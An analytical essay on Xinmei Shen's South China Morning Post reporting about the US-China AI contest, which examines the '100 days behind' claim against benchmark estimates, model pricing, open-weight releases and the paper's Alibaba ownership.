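# Xinmei Shen's reporting on the AI contest between the United States and China

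## Who Xinmei Shen is and how the June 2026 report is built

Xinmei Shen is a technology reporter at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language daily newspaper in Hong Kong. Shen writes about China's technology companies and the rules Beijing sets for them. In recent years, this coverage has included chatbots, the AI models behind them, and the contest between the United States and China to build the best ones. On 11 June 2026, the SCMP published a short piece by Shen from a conference in Shenzhen, where executives compared the two countries. It includes claims, common in coverage of the contest, that Chinese models are close behind American ones, that China is short of computing power, and that its real strength lies in getting AI to ordinary users. The named people who made these claims work for companies that sell AI or the computing that runs it, so it matters who made each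 claim.

### Shen's beat

Some of Shen's earlier AI stories are about surveillance. *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, tells the story of Lao Dongyan, a Beijing resident who decided to fight her neighbourhood's plan to install facial recognition. Shen traced many of the leaks to wrongly configured databases, and the configuration errors to overworked and undereducated tech workers. A shorter item from 2020, *Masked facial recognition data is now being sold online in China*, reports that sellers were offering pictures of people in face masks for as little as 0.05 yuan each, less than one US cent. Both pieces carry the label of Abacus, the SCMP's former technology news unit.

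After ChatGPT's release, Beijing began to write rules for its Chinese rivals. In *Who makes the rules for AI chatbots?*, a South China Morning Post podcast episode, Shen analysed the government's draft guidelines for generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. In August 2023, Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* covered a mass removal two weeks before a new regulation took effect. By 2024 Shen was also covering investment, with a story on how China's largest venture capital deals were shifting towards AI and semiconductors, two fields the government wanted to build up.

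About a third of the readers of the SCMP's China technology news are in the United States, with Singapore and Hong Kong next, according to its technology editor, Zhou Xin, in Telum Media's interview *Telum Talks To... Zhou Xin, Technology Editor, South China Morning Post*. That probably has something to do with how often the paper covers Chinese companies alongside American ones.

### Who owns the newspaper

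Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, agreed to buy the SCMP in December 2015 and completed the purchase in April 2016. The newspaper's owner is therefore a competitor in the contest that its technology desk covers. Alibaba trains and releases its own models. Fortune (2026) described its new video generator, Happy Horse, which some analyses put ahead of the leading product from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alibaba also rents out the computing power that other companies need for AI. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, made the link between the two businesses at an investment conference in Shanghai. In the account that Alibaba Cloud published, Tsai said that no other Chinese company combines a top cloud business with AI that can hold its own. (Baidu, which has a cloud business and models of its own, might dispute that.)

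So a story about how good Chinese models are bears on the owner's business even if it never mentions Alibaba. When the company is mentioned, the SCMP discloses the connection. Shen's June report, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued, experts say* (2026), does this in a separate paragraph: "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post." The disclosure looks routine at the paper, since a similar one appears in an SCMP interview that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried, *Hong Kong PolyU's top AI expert Yang Hongxia eyes 'last mile of generative AI'* (2025), which mentions Alibaba only as one of Yang's former employers.

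Nothing in the June report suggests that Alibaba influenced it, and any business paper might quote an Alibaba executive speaking at a Hong Kong stock exchange event. Readers learn from the disclosure that a source and the newspaper have the same owner, but they need evidence from outside the company to judge whether the source is right.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. If an American model reaches that level on 1 January and a Chinese one on 11 April, the lag is 100 days. The lag does not measure how many people use either model or what each costs to run. It also depends on what counts as matching, because a model can catch up in mathematics while still trailing at long programming jobs.

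Companies release models in two main ways. Customers can use a proprietary model only through its maker's own service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how it responds). News reports, including Shen's, often call these models "open-source", a looser use of the term, since the maker may keep the training data private. Other companies can build products on open-weight models. According to Fortune, the US coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 service on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run both kinds of model.

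In journalism, an attributed claim is a statement that a news report credits to a named source. When a reporter writes that an executive said China is 100 days behind, the reporter vouches only for the executive having said it, not for its being true. The reporter and the newspaper vouch for the claim themselves if it appears without "said" or "according to". The June report has both kinds of sentence, and readers often drop the attribution when they pass a story on.

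### The June 2026 report

The setting was the 2026 HKEX Future Tech Summit. Its host, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), runs the Hong Kong stock exchange and earns fees when companies list there and when investors trade their shares. Fortune noted that two Chinese start-ups that build large models, Z.ai and MiniMax, have already listed in Hong Kong. HKEX therefore had a financial reason to present Chinese AI to investors.

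The first speaker whom Shen quotes spoke on a Thursday, and the SCMP ran the story the same day, with a stated reading time of two minutes. A story like that records what people said on a stage. It leaves very little time to test any of it. The claims in its opening paragraphs come in this order:

1. China has an edge in getting AI applications to everyday users, but its AI companies look increasingly overvalued. Shen credits this to "tech executives and investors", without names.
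2. China lags in computing power but is only "100 days behind" the US in frontier models. This is from Chi Zhang, who runs the finance industry business at Alibaba's cloud division.
3. China's biggest advantages and potential lie in applications, because of its many entrepreneurs and engineers and its stage of economic development. This is Zhang again, and the ownership disclosure follows.
4. In a race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), energy, infrastructure building and open-source models will drive China's growth potential. The source is Lixue Xia, co-founder and chief executive of Infinigence AI.
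5. Competition between the two countries is getting fiercer, Chinese labs' recent models trail American ones closely, and lower costs have led some US firms to switch to Chinese suppliers such as DeepSeek. Shen writes this without crediting anyone.

Zhang's job title suggests that Zhang's customers are banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms have to choose a model and somewhere to run it, and "100 days behind" is reassuring to hear from a Chinese supplier. The stress on applications also suits a cloud company, since every application has to run on somebody's servers. Zhang's admission about computing power is the easiest part of the account to believe, because a cloud provider gains little by telling an audience that its country is short of what it rents out.

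The quotation marks enclose just the phrase "100 days behind". The word "only" is outside them, so it may be Zhang's or it may be Shen's paraphrase, and it makes the measurement sound much more like good news. Shen paraphrases the rest of what Zhang and Xia said.

Xia's company, Infinigence, is a Shanghai provider of AI computing services. Xia names infrastructure and open models as engines of growth, and that growth would bring Infinigence plenty of customers, because a company that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it on. People who sell computing have a reason to overstate the demand for it, but they also know a lot about that demand, so Xia may still be right.

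The uncredited sentences deserve the most care because they look like neutral background. Shen first refers to "increasingly fierce competition between the world's two leading AI powers", which few people would dispute. She then places recent Chinese models, both proprietary and open, close behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is roughly Zhang's claim without the number, and Shen cites no test or outside evaluator for it. A reader who has just seen Zhang's figure could easily take the sentence as confirmation, but it may rest on the same general impression that Zhang was working from. The line also appears under the headline, again without a source, so it is one of the first things a reader sees. Alibaba is one of the Chinese labs in question, though Shen does not name it there.

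The headline also changes the speakers' standing, from "tech executives and investors" in the first sentence to "experts". Although they surely know the business, "experts" suggests people who study the contest, and the speakers Shen names at the start are competing in it. Newspaper editors commonly write headlines, so the word may not have been Shen's choice.

The investors are harder to identify, because Shen mentions them in the first sentence and then focuses on the two executives for the rest of the opening paragraphs. An investor's interests would differ from Zhang's. Investors who already own shares in AI companies don't usually gain by calling them overpriced, though those still hoping to buy do.

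In these opening paragraphs, Shen quotes nobody from an American AI company, although two such companies are the standard of comparison. Shen also quotes no professional model testers, no Chinese officials, and no customers who could explain why a US firm would move to DeepSeek. A same-day story from one conference could hardly have included all of these people, but without them the comparison between the two countries comes entirely from the Chinese side and Shen's own summary.

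### The same habits in other stories

Shen credits claims just as carefully elsewhere, but often to different kinds of sources. In the 2023 story about Apple, Shen's information about the app removals came from Qimai, a Chinese platform that tracks app stores. Spark, a chatbot app from the Chinese company iFlytek, disappeared on a Tuesday and was back on Wednesday morning. Shen cites iFlytek's post for investors, which attributed the disappearance to an update. Apple's reason for the removals came from a screenshot of a notice, shared on X by Zhenlu Zuo, a developer whose app had been removed. In the notice, Apple told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and urged them to follow the rules on synthetic media, which include getting a government licence.

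iFlytek and Zuo both had something at stake in that story, as Zhang and Xia do in the June report. But anyone who opened the Chinese app store could see whether Spark was there. A 100-day gap between two countries' models is a much softer sort of fact, and crediting it properly does not make it any harder.

The venture capital story relies on a single source, the research firm Preqin. Shen reported its finding that China accounted for 90 per cent of the world's venture investment in chip companies in 2023. The sum was US$22.2 billion, up from US$9.5 billion the year before. Preqin could have miscounted, but it was not one of the companies raising the money, and it published its numbers in a report that others could compare with their own.

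Other South China Morning Post coverage follows the same practice when a company rates its own models. In March 2025 the paper reported that Baidu's new model, Ernie 4.5, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o at handling images, audio and video, and attributed the claim to a statement Baidu had posted on WeChat. Baidu named some of the tests, including CCBench and OCRBench, which gave outsiders a starting point for checking the claim. Zhang names no test for the 100-day figure in the remarks Shen quotes.

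## How far Chinese models are said to trail American ones

Chi Zhang's claim that Chinese models are "100 days behind" isn't based on a test, but it is specific enough to check. A hundred days before the Shenzhen summit was 3 March 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Taken literally, the claim means that the best Chinese model in mid-June was about as good as GPT-5.4.

Shen presents the figure as a gap in capabilities, but Zhang may have meant something looser, perhaps a gap between release dates. The two are easy to confuse, and a Chinese lab can release a new flagship 100 days after an American lab without matching it. It is also unclear whose models Zhang was comparing, or on what kind of work. The American side of the comparison had just changed, too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), dates the launch of Anthropic's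 Claude Fable 5 to 9 June, two days before Zhang spoke.

Shen's own phrase, that Chinese models "trail closely behind", is harder to check because it fits a lag of six weeks about as well as one of eight months.

### Other people's estimates

Fortune (2024) recalled Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai's admission that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, and its reporter agreed after visiting the showroom of a Shanghai AI conference. In March 2025, Lee Kai-fu, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, says the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months since.

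Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, sounded much less hopeful in January 2026. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reported that Lin put the odds of any Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs at under 20 per cent over the next three to five years. That doesn't contradict Chi Zhang, who also worked for Alibaba, because Chinese models could stay 100 days behind for five years without ever taking the lead.

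Other researchers doubt that the gap is closing. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that it may be widening, because Chinese labs publish their best models while American labs keep theirs private. According to Index.vn, Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer now at Peking University, said much the same on a podcast and argued that Chinese models do better on tests than in real use. Zhang Chi is a different person from the Alibaba executive who gave the 100-day figure.

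There is no good reason to credit Shen with reporting the Tsai, Lee or Lin estimates. Fortune and Reuters published the first two. OODA Loop's brief on Lin's estimate, *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US*, has no byline.

### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so two AI models can be compared even if they were not given all the same tests.

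To convert scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two days. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first American model to pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The lag then grows until a better Chinese model appears, when it drops. If none had appeared by 11 June, when Zhang spoke, the lag would have been nearly seven months.

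Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was the 14 months Chinese labs took to pass the original GPT-4, which they did in May 2024. Tsai's figure of two years is longer than any lag Epoch AI recorded, and Lee's three months and Zhang's 100 days are both below the minimum.

That series stopped six months before the summit, so Zhang could have been describing a new record. Epoch AI later covered most of the missing period and found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best proprietary ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so this is a fair proxy for the national gap. But the test was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older proprietary model in at least 5 per cent of the statistical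 re-runs. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

Both numbers may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their makers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and that American labs do not always release their best models. Given this evidence, 100 days looks optimistic, though not absurd.

### The US government's eight months

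The lag appears longer than the lower estimates when models are given tests that their developers have not seen. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and called it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months, level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

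GPT-5.4 was 98 days old on the day of the summit. If taken at face value, DeepSeek's results therefore imply a gap close to Zhang's figure of 100 days, though the match may be a coincidence.

The two accounts of DeepSeek V4 differ because they rely on different tests. CAISI used nine, some of which are below.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
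| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the competition mathematics, so there is no gap left to measure. On the private programming test, DeepSeek V4 is 34 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI combined the tests in much the same way as Epoch AI and rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

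CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in this contest, and it built PortBench itself, so outsiders can't easily check that result. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make its estimate of an eight-month lag considerably better evidence than scores from tests a developer picks because its model does best on them.

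### Why 2.7 per cent can also be seven months

China Daily quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, and the two countries had swapped first place several times since early 2025.

The percentage compares scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American lead would fall well below 2.7 per cent, even though the votes were the same.

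The ratings are more useful when converted back into votes. In July, according to The Decoder, Moonshot's new Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's front-end coding test, where models build the visible part of websites, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. That lead of 2.9 per cent is about the size of the American lead in March. Under the usual chess formula, a 48-point lead means that voters prefer the leader about 57 times in 100, so visitors to Arena could barely tell the top models apart in March or July. But several models can answer most people's questions well, and votes on those questions are weak evidence of which model could finish a week of programming.

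To convert a gap in scores into a lag in time, one also has to divide it by the speed of progress, so the lag can shrink while the gap stays the same. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 index points behind the best proprietary ones. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take about seven months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without this reasoning, they would take 16 months.

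A new release can change one measure of the gap without changing the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the American lead in points jumped, but the lag in months, as Epoch AI counts it, stayed the same because it depends on when an American model was last at the Chinese level.

### What 100 days is worth

METR, a research group that tests AI on long tasks, measures models' time horizons, which can express the lag as an amount of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

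If models from both countries follow this trend, with the Chinese ones arriving later, a lag of 3.3 months is 3.3 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.91 of a doubling. Because 2 to the power of 0.91 is about 1.9, the American models can handle tasks nearly twice as long. With Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, the factor is about 3.8. The best public models in METR's November report reached 27 hours, so a model 100 days behind them would manage about 14 hours, and a model seven months behind would manage seven.

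The same lag used to matter less. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that models could do doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026), so a model 100 days ahead could do tasks only 1.4 times as long. China could have halved its lag since then and still be about as far behind on this measure.

The assumption of a single trend, with both countries improving at the same speed, is a big one. METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about level with the frontier of late 2024. That fits a lag of half a year or a little more, but one comparison doesn't establish that the two countries are improving at the same speed. The measurements are also rough. In January 2026, the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, which is more uncertainty about one model than the difference 100 days would make.

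### The shortage of computing power

Zhang told the summit that China still lagged in compute, and Lin had cited the same shortage in January as a reason for pessimism. Lin described Chinese labs as "stretched thin", according to Business Today, which linked the shortage to American export controls on advanced chips. In late 2025, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but eWeek noted reports that Beijing had urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips.

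China's domestic AI chips are weaker than the international leaders and awkward to use. People who work with Huawei's chips repeatedly placed them about two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that different domestic chips often need different software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each.

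Given all this, it is a bit surprising that the lag isn't longer. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored 145 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored about 147 and may have taken well over 100 times Kimi's compute to train.

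One likely explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because the leaders have already found which ideas work. Chinese labs may also get more direct help from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In either case, a lab could stay a few months behind with far less compute and still have poor odds of taking the lead, which is roughly what Lin said.

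Compute also matters after training, and no measure of the lag captures this. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run about ten times as many copies. This is one reason scaling01 argues that the usual figures understate China's lag.

### After Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after the summit, and for a few days Zhang's 100 days looked too cautious. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.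 The SCMP covered the narrowing gap as well, but that story was by a different reporter, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

The longer estimates came from people who looked beyond the first rankings. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months, a debated estimate, to perhaps three to five months. Zhang's figure falls within that range.

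scaling01 calculated the lag in two ways and got very different answers. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, K3 was only about a month and a half behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index, and K3 is particularly good at them. On Epoch AI's index, with a preliminary score of 155.5, K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. This put it just short of GPT-5.4. So on the index that covers more kinds of ability, a model that Moonshot had not even announced at the time of the summit still fell slightly short of what Zhang's claim required in June.

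These lags all measure how long ago an American model was as capable as the Chinese one is now. A buyer may care more about how long China will need to match today's best American model, which can take longer if American models are improving faster. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model launched in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The projection relies on fitted trend lines, so one surprising release could make it wrong. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before its launch. If release dates leave out delays like that, they could easily hide a good part of a 100-day gap.

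K3 was weakest in the hardest domains. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39 per cent, while some American models came close to 90, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found a similar result in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. The testers called the results preliminary. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities.

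Even so, the lag tended to shorten over 18 months. The Decoder reported that the British institute had put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and later revised that to four to seven months.

Estimates from the autumn are even further apart. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. This is again a gap in scores, which is hard to convert into time. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, and pointed to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. OpenAI had also released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. If Chinese labs have relied on American models' answers to keep up, the crackdown could lengthen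 the lag even if their own research goes well.

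## Open-weight models, everyday applications and talent

Shen's June report is more favorable to China on subjects other than frontier models. The speakers credit the country with popular applications, a strong open-source ecosystem and a large supply of engineers and entrepreneurs, and Shen adds low prices. China could have all of these strengths and still trail American labs by seven months. Some of them also conflict slightly, since a company that gives its models away and charges little for its services will struggle to make a profit.

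### Applications in everyday use

Shen attributes the claim that China leads the US in everyday AI apps to executives and investors as a group. Chi Zhang's claim was weaker, at least in Shen's paraphrase. Zhang only compared applications with China's other strengths, so the claim could be true even if China trailed the US in apps.

Zhang gives good reasons, such as China's many engineers, to expect Chinese apps to spread quickly, but they don't show that Chinese apps have spread further than American ones. Showing that would require counting the people in each country who used an AI app in the same month, and the opening of Shen's report has no user figures.

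Even an actual count of users could mislead, because China has about 1.4 billion people and the US about 340 million. Once a quarter of China's population uses AI apps, Chinese users outnumber all Americans. Outside China, American AI apps probably have more users than Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, note that Google and Meta have far larger and more diverse global user bases than their Chinese peers, despite the rapid rise of some Chinese apps. They mean users of any product, not just AI, but a company with that many users can offer them an AI assistant very quickly.

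Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, thinks consumers in China embrace AI while rigid corporate hierarchies hold businesses back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence* topic page for early April 2026. Wong (2026), in *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones*, reported something similar from a forum in Bali. If both are right, China's edge in everyday applications is weakest among large companies, which tend to have the biggest software budgets.

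James Lydotes, who runs equity investments at a New York firm, predicted in Xinhua's *Investors see bright prospects for AI applications in China* (2026) that China would lead in "physical AI", meaning robots and automated machinery, because its manufacturing is the best in the world. Neither source is impartial, since Lydotes was looking for Chinese factory automation to invest in and Xinhua is China's state news agency.

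*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains how such a lead might feed back into the models. Cheap open models let factories and warehouses use AI, which produces data that engineers use to improve the models. The improved models then suit more factories. American export controls cover chips and do little to slow this loop. But the loop helps the country's AI labs only if factories share their data. A factory that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep its data to itself, and privacy is one of the main reasons to download a model.

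### The overvaluation warning

Shen's opening paragraphs give no share price or reason for the warning that Chinese AI companies look increasingly overvalued.

A company with popular products can still be overvalued if its shares cost more than its future profits can justify. Zhipu's (Z.ai's) first results since listing in Hong Kong show how that might happen. Revenue rose 132 per cent but missed estimates, while losses grew 59.5 per cent to 4.72 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post topic page. Investors could read these results as a sign of fast growth or as a sign that the company loses more money as it sells more.

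Chinese companies have risked less money on data centres than American ones, though estimates vary. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence's 2025 figures of at least $350 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google and less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Luong also cites a June 2025 story by Shen that gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $98 billion for China. Chinese spending was therefore roughly between a ninth and just over a quarter of the American total, depending on the estimate and what it counted.

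In mid-June, within a week or so of the summit, the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and shares in Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu, jumped by as much as 48 per cent, according to Tan and Li's Washington Post report, *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices*. Fok's *China AI rally broadens as funds move past overvalued first-tier winners* (2026) reported on 22 June that funds were turning to second-tier companies because the leaders had become too expensive.

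By 29 October the market had fallen, and CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) reported that the downturn had raised concerns about valuations and profitability. Analysts told the broadcaster that it did not necessarily mean trouble for China's wider AI ambitions. The downturn is only loosely consistent with the June warning, which gave no date or price and so would look right after almost any fall.

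### Why labs give their models away

By the time of the summit, most leading Chinese labs had spent more than a year releasing open-weight models.

| Date | Open-weight release | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning close to the best American models at a lower cost |
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Alibaba opened every model in the family |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Near-frontier scores with little training compute |
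| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | First open model to reach gold-medal level on International Math Olympiad problems |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor built its Composer 2 coding service on it |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | The most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Briefly seemed to close most of the gap |

A model with open weights is easier for customers to adopt because developers can try it without a contract, tailor it to a narrow job and run it on any suitable hardware. Aleksander Mordvinov, who runs an AI banking start-up in Thailand, told Tan and Li that the whole company was built on Qwen because the data had to stay under local control. Cherie Shi of MiniMax said governments like to run AI in their own data centres for similar reasons.

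The maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, cited the American block on Anthropic's models when he told a forum in Paris that Europe had all its eggs in one basket. Tsai had a commercial interest in promoting an alternative, but the block had given European buyers a real reason to want one.

Developers then build on what they already know, and each model derived from Qwen gives the next developer a small reason to start from Qwen as well. Luong found that by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

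Downloads are the usual measure of who is ahead. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 17.1 per cent by August 2025, just over one percentage point above the American share of 15.86 per cent. Developers from other countries accounted for the remaining two-thirds. Downloads also don't measure use, since a hobbyist may download a model and never open it, while a company may download one once and serve a million customers with it. The biggest problem is that the count leaves out proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, China's strongest rivals.

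The maker gives up control over who sells the model. Moonshot can charge for running Kimi on its own servers, but any other company with enough chips can offer the same model, so Moonshot can't charge much more than the cost of running it. Rivals can also study the weights and build on them, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller versions of R1 on top of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.

Alibaba can give its models away more easily than a start-up can, because it rents out computing. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes open source as an infrastructure strategy for the company, in which a free model attracts developers and some of them run it on Alibaba's cloud. Labs without a cloud business have a harder time making money from free models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls the long-term viability of the various business plans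 uncertain.

In the spring of 2026 some companies began to keep their best models proprietary. In April 2025 Alibaba had said that all its Qwen3 models were open source (Fortune, 2025). A year later it released three proprietary models within a week, according to the South China Morning Post topic page. In its headline, the newspaper gave revenue and performance as the motives. Zhipu also closed some of its new models. Two of the open-source ecosystem's main contributors were therefore partly withdrawing from it when Lixue Xia of Infinigence praised it in June. Shen's reference to new "proprietary and open-source models" describes the moment better than Xia's remark does.

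The turn didn't last, at least not in a simple form. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Alibaba released the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8, on 13 August, the same day DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro. Baidu had earlier moved from closed models to openly releasing some of its flagships. These companies seem to decide release by release, so it would be risky to treat openness as a fixed feature of Chinese AI.

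### Do low prices win American customers?

Shen states without a source that lower costs have led some US firms to switch to Chinese vendors such as DeepSeek, which is generally correct. Airbnb replaced its customer service AI with Alibaba's Qwen, and Pinterest uses Chinese models in its recommendation engine, according to eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce*. Cursor also uses a Chinese model, Kimi. Sheehan and Zhuang found that US start-ups often attribute such choices to a combination of performance and cost.

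None of these three examples is identified as a DeepSeek customer, though, and "vendors" may be the wrong word. An American company that downloads Qwen and runs it on American servers pays Alibaba nothing. Shen's sentence does not distinguish between using a Chinese model and buying from a Chinese supplier, a difference that matters to the supplier's shareholders.

Luong compares the prices of two models that both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Both figures blend the prices for input and output. A company that used a billion tokens a month would pay $1,200 for Kimi and about four times as much, $4,810, for GPT-5.2.

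The cost of a job depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails, as well as on the price per token. If Kimi needed twice as many tokens for the same work, its price advantage would halve. On CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek V4 solved 44 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent. Suppose a model with the lower success rate costs a quarter as much per attempt. It needs about 1.8 times as many attempts for each success, so its price advantage falls from a factor of four to about 2.3. That is still a large saving if software can detect the failures automatically, but if an engineer has to find them, a few hours of salary will cancel it out.

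This is why the same prices attract some buyers but not others. A salesperson at a Chinese AI company told Tan and Li that 80 per cent of the value at a much lower cost was enough to take the market. Bo Bai's Singapore financial technology company, MetaComp, had started on open Chinese models but switched after Anthropic released a feature for teaching Claude repeatable workflows. "We threw away everything," Bai said, and the company started again with Claude.

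The low price comes partly from engineering. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, so it needs far less computing than its size suggests. But Luong notes that leading models everywhere now use this design, so it can't explain the whole difference from American prices. State subsidies and Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software also keep prices down.

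Prices may not stay this low, because China is short of compute and can sell tokens cheaply only while it has chips free to produce them. In April, a story on the South China Morning Post topic page reported that heavy use was straining supply and pushing up cloud prices there.

### Engineers at home and abroad

Zhang's remark about talent was about how many engineers and entrepreneurs China has, not whether researchers are moving there. Most of those engineers and entrepreneurs build products and never publish research, so studies of elite researchers test the claim only indirectly.

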